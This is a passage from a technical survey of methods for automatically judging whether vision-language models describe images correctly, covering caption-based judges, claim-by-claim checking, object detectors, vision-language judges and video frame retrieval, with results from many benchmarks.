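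This distance increases both when the target invents something and when it omits something. Human annotators had marked only inventions, so Li and colleagues used a version of the distance that ignores omissions when comparing with them. They also tested two judges based on language models. MMHal uses GPT-4 to rate how badly a response departs from the image, on a scale from 0 to 6, and HaELM is a detector built on the text model LLaMA.

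When Li and colleagues judged the same 20 samples three times, the scores' standard deviation was 6.5% of the mean for MMHal, 2.1% for HaELM and less than 0.4% for the graph edit distance. The sample is very small, and stability is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. The scene-graph judge also has little room to vary because much of it is a fixed calculation.

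On 50 images for each of four target models, the correlation between the scene-graph score and the number of errors people marked ranged from 0.22 to 0.33. For MMHal it ranged from −0.02 to 0.33, and MMHal did better on one of the four targets, Qwen3-VL-8B. With 50 images, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.55, so these results can't establish which judge is better. Even at a correlation of 0.33, the score accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the human counts.

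Some of the errors arise when the language model splits the target's text into facts. In a check of 50 responses, it extracted 231 facts, of which 21 were wrong, and missed another 29. The graph can also be incomplete. If it includes the clock but not the time, the judge can't check "ten past two", and if it omits the clock, any clock the target mentions will seem invented. Most web photographs have no annotated graph. Li and colleagues also used graphs that software had built automatically, but that software can leave things out or add things that aren't in the image, just as a captioner can.

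### How judges behave without the evidence

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect of withholding evidence from a judge, in a study of text, not images. They ran the same judge model under two conditions. The "blind" judge read the answer, and in some tests the question too. The "informed" judge also read the source material the answer was supposed to follow.

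In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. Without seeing the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three separate runs, because the error could not be detected from the reply alone. When it was given the passages, one of which quoted $100 to $300 per square foot, it flagged the reply.

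On 1,100 claims with human labels, three judges without the source documents had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, the same judges scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it did worse than the cheapest did with them.

A judge without the evidence can still catch most errors, but it can also wrongly flag many correct statements. On sentences from news summaries, a judge that couldn't see the original article flagged 93% of the false sentences and 80% of the correct ones. When it could see the article, it flagged 31% of the correct ones.

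A judge that reads a caption is not blind in this sense, because it has some evidence. It is more like a judge in another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, which received a correct human-written summary instead of the article. Like a good caption, the summary was true but selective. This judge did no better than the blind one (0.552 against 0.565). Kumar and colleagues think it rejected true sentences because the summary did not mention them. Adding the summary to the full article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. A reference answer did help on questions with one correct answer.

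If the same holds for images, captions are a poor basis for judging free descriptions, because the target may correctly mention a vase that the captioner left out. They should work better for short questions whose answers the caption states. Both claims extrapolate from text, and most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed.

They also found that a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its recall. A tester could apply this to images by showing the captioner the question, but not the target's answer, so that the caption covers the relevant part of the image. For a question about the time, the captioner would describe the clock face rather than the wall. This requires a new caption for every question, and the verdict then depends on whether the captioner can read a clock.

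### The case for captions

Checking images through captions takes little compute because one caption can serve many questions. Qwen2.5 72B answered about 21 CaptionQA questions a second on a single graphics card. At that rate, a language model could check the hundred thousand chair answers in about 80 minutes once the captions were written. The tester could then reuse the captions for the next target model.

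Someone who disputes a verdict can also compare the caption with the photograph to see whether the captioner described it wrongly or the language model misinterpreted the caption. They can then correct the caption and run the language model on it again.

A tester can look for gaps before the search begins, for example by counting how many captions of dining rooms say how many chairs there are. Letting the language model answer "cannot tell" also reveals gaps. If it gives that verdict on most questions about partly hidden chairs, the tester learns that the search has hardly examined such cases. A judge that had to accept or reject every answer would hide this gap.

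Finally, the tester can choose a captioner and a language model that are both unrelated to the target, since Saito and colleagues found that models tend to miss errors in their own captions. Only the captioner processes the image, so no other part of the judge could share an image encoder with the target. The tester can replace it with a captioner built on a different encoder, keep everything else the same, and have a person review the answers whose verdicts change.

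## Checking a description claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking starts from the target's text, so it doesn't depend on which details a captioner mentions. A language model splits that text into *atomic claims*, each asserting one thing, and a checker compares them with the image.

*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) uses a simple version of claim-by-claim checking. Its prompt for splitting a description into claims contains one example, which turns "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three sentences. A vision-language model then receives the image and each claim with the question "True or False?", and the method keeps the claim if "True" is sufficiently more probable than "False".

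### From lists of objects to claims

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks only objects. It searches a caption for words from a fixed list and compares them with the objects that people have marked in the photograph. The photographs usually come from COCO, a collection labeled for 80 kinds of object. CHAIR reports the share of object mentions that are invented and the share of sentences that contain at least one invented object.

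Checking a description against a fixed list of objects misses invented objects that are not on the list. In *CLOSE* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B invented 312 objects in its descriptions of 500 images, and 153 of them were outside the benchmark's vocabulary. When the system checked only words in that vocabulary as the model wrote, the number of invented objects outside it rose to 210, because the model replaced some rejected words with unlisted ones.

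CHAIR also treats every mention of an object as a claim that the image shows it. But "a bench for people to sit on" doesn't claim that the image shows any people. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, found that CHAIR counts about half of such mentions as inventions. Such mentions make up 1.3% of the object mentions in captions by LLaVA-1.5 and 5% in those by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At these rates, they would account for only about 2% of CHAIR's flags on LLaVA-1.5 but more than a third on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which invents far fewer objects. A language model can make the same mistake when it splits a caption into claims. Hsu and colleagues also tested a metric that asks a language model which objects a caption implies. It handled "no cars are visible" well but counted more than half of the hedged mentions, such as "possibly a remote control", as inventions.

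POPE avoids this problem by asking the target yes/no questions about single objects. According to *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), each image gets three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, common in general, or likely to appear alongside the objects in the image. But a model that answers these questions correctly may still mention a bench that isn't there when it describes the scene freely. FaithScore, which scores each claim in a description one or zero, checks free text and covers more than objects.

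To check a generated image, researchers can split the user's prompt into claims. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write two questions for each element of a prompt, such as "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model answered the questions from the prompt, and the researchers dropped those on which the two models disagreed. People found 7 of 1,000 remaining questions unreasonable. A vision-language model then answered the questions from the image, and the score was the share it got right. This score correlated with human ratings at 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for a caption-based method. The Davidsonian Scene Graph (2023) arranges the questions by dependency. It asks whether the dog is wet only if there is a dog, because otherwise one missing dog could count as several errors.

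### OmniHallu

*OmniHallu*, from September 2026, extends the approach to images, video and audio, using GPT-4.1 to split the text into claims. On 300 samples that people had also split, GPT-4.1's claims covered 92% of the human ones, with a redundancy of 1.15, which presumably means about 15% more claims than necessary. For images alone, coverage was better at 96%, and so was redundancy at 1.08. A checker can't catch an error in a claim that the splitter omits, and it may raise a false alarm each time a claim is repeated.

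For images, the object detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro checks whether the described objects are present. Three vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1, vote on claims about attributes, relations and events. GPT-5.2 then reads the verdicts and their evidence and gives a final label with a reason.

The researchers compared this system with single models that checked claims without tools and with UNIHD, an earlier system that also splits text and calls tools. On claims from descriptions of photographs, the results were:

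| Method | False claims caught (recall) | True claims flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 74% | 19% |
| UNIHD with GPT-4.1 | 77% | 20% |
| OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 | 81% | 17% |

The last row is approximate because the precision and recall figures for *OmniHallu* are slightly inconsistent. The full system costs about $0.12 per sample, six times as much as GPT-4.1 alone. Checking a hundred thousand descriptions would therefore cost about $12,000 instead of $2,000.

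Much of the improvement comes from the stronger final model. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over true and false claims. On photographs, the new system scored 83.0 with GPT-5.2 as the final model but 78.4 with GPT-4.1. The latter score is slightly below UNIHD's 78.9 with GPT-4.1 and only 1.5 points above the 76.9 that GPT-4.1 scored alone. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.2 alone. Splitting did help the system, whose score fell to 75.0 without it.

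Two features of the test probably inflate the scores of all these methods. The researchers discarded about 24% of the samples because the three annotators disagreed, and those samples are likely to be the hard ones. The three annotators were also among the four models that wrote the descriptions, so a model often voted on its own description, and majority voting can't correct an error that all three share.

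### How errors add up over a description

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that 20 true claims all pass is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. A completely correct description therefore contains at least one rejected claim 46% of the time. With n true claims and a false alarm rate of f per claim, the chance is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To wrongly reject a claim in only 5% of correct descriptions with 20 claims, a checker would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per claim. At the 17% measured for *OmniHallu*, it would wrongly reject at least one claim in more than half of correct descriptions with only four claims.

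Independence is a strong assumption, because a dark or cluttered photograph may cause several false alarms at once, which concentrates them in fewer descriptions. If the checker always rejected either all 20 claims in a correct description or none of them, false alarms would affect only 3% of correct descriptions. The real figure probably lies between 3% and 46%, and the tester can measure it by running the checker on descriptions that people have found correct.

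False alarms can also make recall look better than it is. If a description has one false claim among 20, a checker that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 3% of true ones will reject at least one claim 89% of the time. The rate is above 80% because the checker sometimes misses the false claim but rejects a true one. A test that compares only whole-description verdicts would count these cases as successes.

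Better checking of each claim helps most with long descriptions. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of image generators, a vision-language model agreed with people on 68% of 117 harder questions when it answered directly, and on 92% when it had to ground its answer in evidence from the image.

### Rules for combining verdicts

The 46% figure applies if a tester rejects a description whenever any claim fails. This strict rule catches isolated errors but raises many false alarms. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tested it on text in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. For each claim in a news summary, their system subtracts the strongest contradiction it finds in the article from the strongest support, and flags the summary if any result is zero or less. Recall was 96% to 100% and precision 58% to 64%, depending on which model split the summary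 into claims. When the same checker judged each summary as a whole, recall was 52% and precision 83%. Splitting may not explain the whole difference, because the claim-by-claim version also searched the article in smaller pieces. On summaries of dialogues, the claim-by-claim version's precision was only 21% to 22%.

Averaging has the opposite weakness. One false claim among 20 still leaves a score of 95%, and a target can raise its average by adding safe statements such as "the photograph is in colour". When people checked images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the images met 84% of the individual requirements in the prompts but satisfied only 31% of the prompts completely. An average is reasonable for comparing models but poor for finding individual failures.

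Kamath and colleagues propose a compromise, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the checker assigns to the correct answer for each requirement. This is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities, and one low value lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary average. If three claims have a probability of 0.99 and a fourth has 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.76 but the geometric mean is 0.47. The difference is smaller in longer texts: with 19 claims at 0.99 and one at 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.94 and the geometric mean is 0.85.

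In their test, a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time with the geometric mean, 93.0% with the ordinary average of the probabilities, and 91.6% with the yes-or-no scoring of Hu and colleagues. The test suits the geometric mean, since an image counted as correct only if it met every requirement. The prompts also had at most ten elements and came from templates, so there were no splitting errors.

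VQAScore, a simpler method, asks one question about the whole prompt and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), it agreed with human ratings better than earlier methods did, though mostly on prompts with a simple structure. In the test by Kamath and colleagues, it reached 92.4%, only about two points below the best claim-by-claim score, with one question instead of up to ten. Splitting a prompt into claims may therefore add little when the tester only needs to know whether an output is wrong. Its larger benefit is showing which part is wrong.

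A tester searching for failures can list the rejected claims separately, without combining the verdicts, and group them by kind, for instance all the rejected chair counts. A false alarm then no longer causes a whole description to be rejected, but false alarms still make up much of the list when false claims are rare.

### Object detectors as checkers

An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image and gives each box a label and a score. Older detectors recognize a fixed set of objects, while *open-vocabulary* detectors, such as Grounding DINO, can search for any phrase. Detectors don't generate text, so they won't add a bench just because one would fit in a sentence about a park. A detector can confirm that an object is present, count the boxes and compare their positions, but it can't read the clock it finds on the wall. Hu and colleagues note that checks of this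 kind miss many details, including activities, materials, weather and time.

Even checks of position are only approximate. *GenEval* (2023), a benchmark for image generators, infers spatial relations from the coordinates of bounding boxes. Kamath and colleagues say it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. At its release, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of people.

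Kamath and colleagues later collected more than 23,000 human judgments on images from eight generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, people accepted 42.5% of the images and the automatic check accepted 44.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, people accepted 93.1% and the check accepted only 75.4%. The researchers attribute this gap to a change in the images. The detector was trained on COCO, where people or chairs usually surround a dining table, and it can fail to recognise tables in newer images that look different.

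But a judge with constant error rates would produce much of the same gap. If it rejected 20% of correct images and accepted 19% of incorrect ones, it would accept about 45% of the images from the first generator and 76% from the second. These error rates fit some of the generators in between less well. As in a search where errors are rare, false alarms make up a growing share of the flagged errors as the generators improve, even if the detector gets no worse. In an extreme case from *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that the original check had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. If GPT-5.5 was right, the precision of the original check was 16%.

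Detectors also report things that aren't there. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that the detector OmDet often did this, and that cross-checking between detectors reduced the problem. When the detector is the judge, each such error can let an invented object pass. Adjusting the detection threshold trades false detections against missed objects. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), which removed essential parts of objects from photographs, OWLv2 usually did not report the removed parts at its default threshold, but it overlooked some parts in the original photographs. At a lower threshold, it found more of the real parts but also produced false detections.

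*Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector "not an infallible fact judge" because its score changes with the wording of the query and background textures can trigger it. The paper's method searches for each object with four wordings, such as "bench" and "a photo of bench", and averages the best score from each. It also measures whether the best boxes overlap and how far each one outscores the next-best box. The final score is the geometric mean of the two parts, so it is high only when the match is strong and the location is stable.

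Removing the low-scoring objects from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 COCO images cut the share of sentences with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Removing the same number of objects at random cut it only to 43.4%. But the method rejected 464 claims and the descriptions contained 373 clear inventions, so it must have removed dozens of real objects even if it caught every invention.

On one set of difficult POPE questions, a detector with a single wording raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 77.7% to 80.2%. Averaging over four wordings raised it to 80.5%, and adding the location check raised it to 82.0%. On POPE's easier questions, where the absent objects are chosen at random, the full method lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 88.5%. Ren and colleagues also warn about small or partly hidden objects and several objects of the same kind. In a dining room with five identical chairs, the detector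 may pick out a different chair for each of the four wordings, which lowers the score for "chair" even though the chairs are there.

A detector can also be related to the target model. OWL-ViT, the detector in these tests, matches image regions to text with a pair of encoders trained like CLIP's, and LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so the two may miss some of the same objects even though only LLaVA-1.5 writes text.

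## How often vision-language judges miss errors when they see the image

A vision-language judge sees the image itself, so it doesn't depend on a captioner to mention the clock, and unlike an object detector, it can try to read the time. It still misses many errors, and how many depends heavily on the form of verdict the tester asks for.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often vision-language judges miss errors when they see the image, using a benchmark called FOCUS. The researchers started with 600 images and questions from seven existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, people reviewed them, and Gemini then produced altered copies of the answers, each with one kind of error. One copy changed three strawberries on a tablecloth to raspberries, and another gave a pedestrian a red shopping bag that isn't in the picture. To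 test judges of image generators, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro Image draw pictures for 750 prompts and then edit errors into them, such as a shadow that points towards the light.

Annotators compared every altered output with its original. They rejected errors that were too obvious or made no sense, and labelled some changes, such as paraphrases, as harmless. That left 1,253 errors in text answers and 1,844 in images, covering 39 kinds of error, plus 992 harmless changes. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, each at its highest reasoning setting.

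### Three ways of asking for a verdict

In single-answer scoring, the judge rated the correct output and the altered one separately, from 1 to 5, and missed the error if both got the same score. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw both outputs together, once in each order, and missed the error if it didn't choose only the correct output. In reference-guided scoring, the judge received the correct output as a model answer and missed the error if it still gave the altered output full marks.

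Khan and colleagues also varied the prompt in the first two modes. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, while others added a scoring guide, a list of separate qualities to rate (such as trustworthiness and completeness), or both. The ranges below cover all four judges and all the prompts.

| Scoring mode | Errors missed in text answers | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer scoring | 24.6% to 47.6% | 32.1% to 56.3% |
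| Pairwise comparison | 11.6% to 22.8% | 17.7% to 36.1% |
| Reference-guided scoring | 15.1% to 21.8% | 21.7% to 30.0% |

At the single-answer rates for text, the earlier search with 2,000 errors among 100,000 outputs would miss between about 490 and 950 of them.

No judge was best in every test. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the fewest errors in text answers when it rated one answer at a time on separate qualities, but it missed the most in pairwise comparison with the simplest prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in most of the pairwise tests.

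When scoring text answers one at a time, the judges had most trouble detecting errors about visible details, such as an object's identity, colour or position, and errors that distorted the meaning of a scene, such as calling a kimono a sari. In generated images, they had most trouble with violations of physics or common sense, and least with scenes that were unfinished or mixed clashing styles. A search that relies on such a judge would therefore tend to under-report misidentified objects and wrong colours, which are common mistakes among vision-language models.

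Raising the judges' reasoning setting had mixed effects. When judges scored text answers one at a time, a higher setting reduced misses. When they scored images one at a time, they did best at the medium setting and missed many errors at the high one. In pairwise comparison, higher settings generally made the judges worse. Khan and colleagues could only speculate about the cause because they had no access to the models' full reasoning.

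Sometimes a judge described an error in its written justification but didn't lower the score. To find such cases, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the Gemini judge's justifications for any mention of a mistake. This found only a few more errors, mostly in single-answer scoring. A tester who already stores the justifications can add this search with little extra work, but most of the missed errors don't appear in them.

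### Scores that change when nothing is wrong

A harmless paraphrase should get the same score as the original. But in single-answer scoring of text, the judges changed their scores almost as often after harmless changes (50% to 74%) as after errors (52% to 75%).

Individual judges did not separate errors from harmless changes well either. The largest gap on text was 11 percentage points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the simplest prompt, where the score changed after 68% of errors and 57% of harmless changes. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 changed its scores slightly more often after harmless changes than after errors. On images, the largest gap was 14 points. Treating any score change as a sign of an error would therefore give a Youden's J of at most 0.11 for text and 0.14 for images, where 0 means no better than chance.

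Asking for separate ratings cut Claude Opus 4.6's misses on text from 41.6% to 24.6%, but it also raised the share of harmless changes that affected the score from 57% to 74%, so it helped less than the miss rates suggest. With several ratings, there are more chances for one of them to change for no good reason. The measure counts rises in the score as well as falls, so counting only falls might give a clearer signal. The annotators may also have been too generous in calling changes harmless.

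The same problem was worse in pairwise comparison. The prompt allowed ties, but the judges preferred one version in 78% to 88% of the harmless text pairs. They chose the correct answer in 77% to 88% of the pairs with an error. A preference for one answer is therefore poor evidence that the other contains a mistake.

When given a reference answer, the judges gave less than full marks to between 74% and 83% of the harmless text changes. A tester who flagged everything below full marks would catch about 80% of the planted errors but also reject most correct answers with slightly different wording.

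### Why failure searches use the weakest mode

Testers searching for failures usually have no correct output to compare with the target's answer, so they have to use single-answer scoring, the mode with the highest miss rates.

FOCUS probably overstates how well single-answer scoring detects errors, too. It counts an error as detected if the wrong answer gets a different score from the correct one, but a tester has only the wrong answer's score. Suppose the judge gives the correct strawberry answer a 5 and the wrong raspberry answer a 4. FOCUS counts that as a detection, but a tester who flags scores of 3 or below would accept both answers. Flagging everything below 5 would catch the raspberry answer, but it would also flag every correct answer that the judge rated 4. Because FOCUS sets no threshold, its results don't show the recall or false alarm rate that a tester would get.

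However, FOCUS prompted its judges to assess quality in general, and a long answer with one wrong fruit may well deserve a 4. The verifier in Jain and colleagues' search only had to decide whether a short answer was right. Testers can also narrow the task for long answers by splitting them into claims. The miss rates in FOCUS may therefore overstate how often a judge with a more specific task would miss errors.

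The advantage of pairwise comparison may also be smaller than it looks. A judge that detects no errors and picks one of two answers at random will be right half the time. If the judges guessed this way whenever they missed an error, their failure rates of 11.6% to 22.8% on the text pairs would mean they missed 23% to 46% of the errors, almost the same range as for single-answer scoring. The judges could have called a tie instead of guessing, but they seldom did on the harmless pairs.

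Some testers might put the same question to another model to get a second answer for pairwise comparison, but nobody knows whether that answer is correct. If the target counts four chairs and the other model counts five, at least one is wrong, and the judge still has to work out which. If both count four and there are five, the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

### Planted errors and natural ones

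Because the researchers planted the errors in FOCUS, they know where each one is and can measure misses without having people search thousands of accepted outputs. But these errors differ from a target model's own mistakes in several ways.

Some of the alterations leave an answer less informative but still true. One kind replaces specific words with vaguer ones, so that "orange tabby cat" becomes "feline". Another removes an important detail, and a third strips out mood and nuance. Together they make up 174 of the 1,253 altered text answers, or about 14%. A judge looking for false statements should accept these answers. All three kinds belong to the two broad categories that were hardest in single-answer scoring, so they may account for part of the difficulty.

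The annotators also removed obvious errors, so the remaining ones are harder to detect than a random sample would be. But a planted error can fall anywhere in an answer, including on a bowl of fruit in plain view. Natural errors are more likely where the image is hard for models to read, such as a chair half hidden behind a table, and the judge may have trouble with the same part of the image. Planted errors could therefore understate or overstate how well a judge finds natural ones.

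Each reference answer differed from the altered output only in the planted error, so the judge could find the error by comparing two nearly identical texts. When Khan and colleagues generated new references with different wording, Gemini's miss rate on text rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. On images, the new references lowered the miss rate from 21.7% to 16.5% for Gemini and from 27.8% to 17.3% for Qwen.

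Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the correct answers and the errors, and it was also one of the judges. Any preference for its own style probably matters little, because the altered answers keep nearly all of its wording. Image selection is a bigger concern. Every text item began with an answer that Gemini wrote and people approved, so the benchmark over-represents images that Gemini can interpret. That could explain some of its lead in pairwise comparison. But it didn't have the same lead when scoring text answers one at a time, and the other three judges also missed many errors.

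### Preferring an answer and finding an error

Most other tests of vision-language judges measure how often a judge prefers the same output as people do, not how often it misses errors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators in judging answers to questions about images. With ties left out, GPT-4V, the best judge, agreed with people on 77% of pairs. But when it scored answers one at a time, the correlation between its scores and the human ones was only 0.49. Several other models gave most answers about 4 out of 5, and Gemini seldom gave a 1 or a 2. Such a judge can still rank some pairs correctly, but a tester who relied on low scores to flag errors would flag almost nothing.

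Later benchmarks used harder pairs. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) tested 16 models on deliberately difficult cases and found that larger models did better, while extra computation during judging helped only some models. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs with expert labels. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72% on these pairs.

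*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks with 1,000 pairs each: generating images, editing them, producing text mixed with images, and reasoning about images. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 74% to 80% of pairs, depending on the task, and GPT-5 on 70% to 74%. Human agreement was above 90%.

The human figure is high partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. For the first three tasks, they dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. Before that, they ran nine judge models on every pair and discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This earlier step removed easy pairs, but also any pair on which nearly all the judges made the same mistake. The benchmark may therefore contain few pairs that reveal weaknesses the judges share.

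The reasoning task comes closest to error detection, because one response in each pair has a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. When both responses were text and one had the wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 82% of the time, GPT-5 80% and GPT-4o 57%. When only the wrong response included images, such as sketches made while working on the problem, accuracy fell to 72% for Gemini 3 Pro, 40% for GPT-5 and 18% for GPT-4o. Most of the judges preferred the wrong response in these pairs.

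Judges found it harder to tell apart two images or texts by the same model than two by different models. On the first three tasks, the best judges scored 5 to 13 points lower on same-model pairs. Taking the majority of nine verdicts improved the GPT and Gemini judges by only about one point and did not improve the Qwen3-VL judges.

People can also prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with errors. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, clarity or the absence of invented details. On 206 of the 299 open-ended prompts, annotators preferred one response on some criterion and the other response on another, though the researchers had favoured such cases when selecting prompts. If a judge prefers a longer description that covers more of the scene but invents a vase, that overall preference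 doesn't show whether the judge noticed the error.

The best judge, o4-mini, was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning problems. These figures are lower than its accuracy on individual criteria because each prompt has more than three criteria on average. For the open-ended prompts, o4-mini was right on about 70% of individual criteria. If its mistakes were independent, that accuracy would make it right on every criterion for about 30% of prompts.

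For a failure search, the criterion about invented or false details matters most. On the open-ended prompts, GPT-5 was right on this criterion 76% of the time and o4-mini 66%, although o4-mini had a slightly higher average across all five criteria. GPT-4o was the best judge of expressiveness, at 76%, but, like o4-mini, scored 66% on invented details. A judge chosen for its overall agreement with people could therefore be worse at finding errors than another judge.

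Training a judge on overall preferences can make this problem worse. On the open-ended prompts, LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained as a judge, preferred the response with fewer invented details 30% of the time, compared with 43% for the model it was built from. Both scored below chance, which suggests they often favoured the response with more invented details.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how judges assess reasoning separately from the correctness of the final answer. In 738 of its 3,712 response pairs, both responses reach the right answer, but one contains a planted misreading of the image, a logical fallacy or a slip such as a copying error. Other pairs compare a correct answer given without explanation to a long, plausible argument for a wrong one. Small judge models were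 often insensitive to reasoning errors and influenced by response length, and stronger commercial models had these weaknesses too.

In all these tests, the judge sees two responses and only has to pick the better one. If a photograph shows five chairs, the target says four and a rival says three, the judge can reasonably prefer "four", but a failure search should flag that answer as wrong. A judge can also pick the better response without being able to say what is wrong with the other.

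*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of answers for visually impaired users, asks the judge to name the failures in a single answer. The researchers planted either one failure or two together, such as a mistake in perception and another in the recommended action. This is stricter than checking whether a score falls, because a judge that lowers the score for the wrong reason gets no credit.

*Beyond Correctness* (August 2026) uses a model's own outputs, comparing five candidate judges with human labels on 2,500 responses from versions of the model Hy3-Vision. The labels mark unwanted patterns in how the model responds rather than false answers, but the paper does report precision and recall for single outputs. Both were lower and varied more between judges on two of the labels. The researchers kept the share of responses with a suspected unwanted pattern at about 70% to have enough examples. With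 the same error rates, precision would be much lower in a search where few outputs are wrong.

### Video and evidence that never reaches the judge

A judge can usually receive a whole photograph but not a hundred hours of video, so another component has to choose which frames to send it. That choice can determine the verdict, much as a caption can when it leaves out the time on a clock.

*PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, September 2026) tested how well judges detect visual errors, using about 100 hours of YouTube videos in each of seven subject areas. Every question required evidence from two separate video segments. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct answer several paragraphs long, then four versions with visual errors of increasing severity, such as a wrong colour or gesture. The judge chose the better of two versions. Retrieval software found the 64 half-minute clips that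 best matched the question and gave the judge two frames from each, along with the audio or a transcript.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, did best, judging 75.4% of the 630 pairs correctly. Qwen-3.8-Max followed with 73.9% and GPT-5.6-Terra with 72.5%. Three models trained as judges scored between 47.8% and 52.7%, no better than guessing. On a sample of 152 pairs, people agreed with the intended answer 93.0% of the time.

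Islam and Song then examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% of them, the retrieval software never found the deciding evidence. In another 15%, it found the right clip, but neither of the two frames showed the deciding moment. In about 16%, the judge had the evidence but other material misled it, and in only about 6% it misread a clear frame. They attributed the remaining 2% to wrong labels.

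Other results fit this explanation. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more detailed frames improved its accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and raising its reasoning from low to high added only half a point. Qwen-3.7-Flash scored 73.6% when the search covered only the two relevant segments, about an hour of video, and 67.5% when it covered all 100 hours.

But the 100 cases probably overstate how often missing evidence causes errors. The four judges relied on the same retrieval software, so if it missed the deciding moment, they all lacked the same evidence. Cases that all the strongest judges got wrong are therefore more likely to involve missing frames than an individual judge's errors are. The share of misreadings could also be higher for photographs, where the judge receives the whole image.

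When a judge gets a verdict wrong, the tester needs better retrieval if the deciding frame was missing, or a stronger judge if the judge misread the frame. Storing the frames with each verdict lets a person tell which problem occurred. The tester can then set aside verdicts for which the judge had no relevant frame, instead of counting them as evidence about the target.

Another result suggests that the judges often chose correctly without seeing the evidence. In one condition, Islam and Song spaced the 128 frames evenly over the 100 hours regardless of the question, or one frame every 47 minutes. The evidence from each segment lasts at most seven and a half minutes, so a frame would fall within it at most about one time in six. Gemini 3.7 Flash still chose the better answer 71.0% of the time, only 4.4 points below its result with retrieval. The researchers had tried to remove answers that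 a model could rank from the text alone, but they rejected a set only if two models both recovered its full order, so individual pairs could still differ in ways that a judge can detect from the wording.

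## Whether judges use the image at all

Islam and Song's results suggest that a judge can achieve much of its accuracy from the wording of the answers alone. The simplest way to measure how much is to remove the image and see how far the judge's accuracy falls.

### Removing the image

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with six judges on answer pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer people preferred, so guessing gives 50%.

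| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

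The image added at most 2.9 points on the first benchmark and 4.0 on the second. Two judges did slightly better on the first benchmark without the image.

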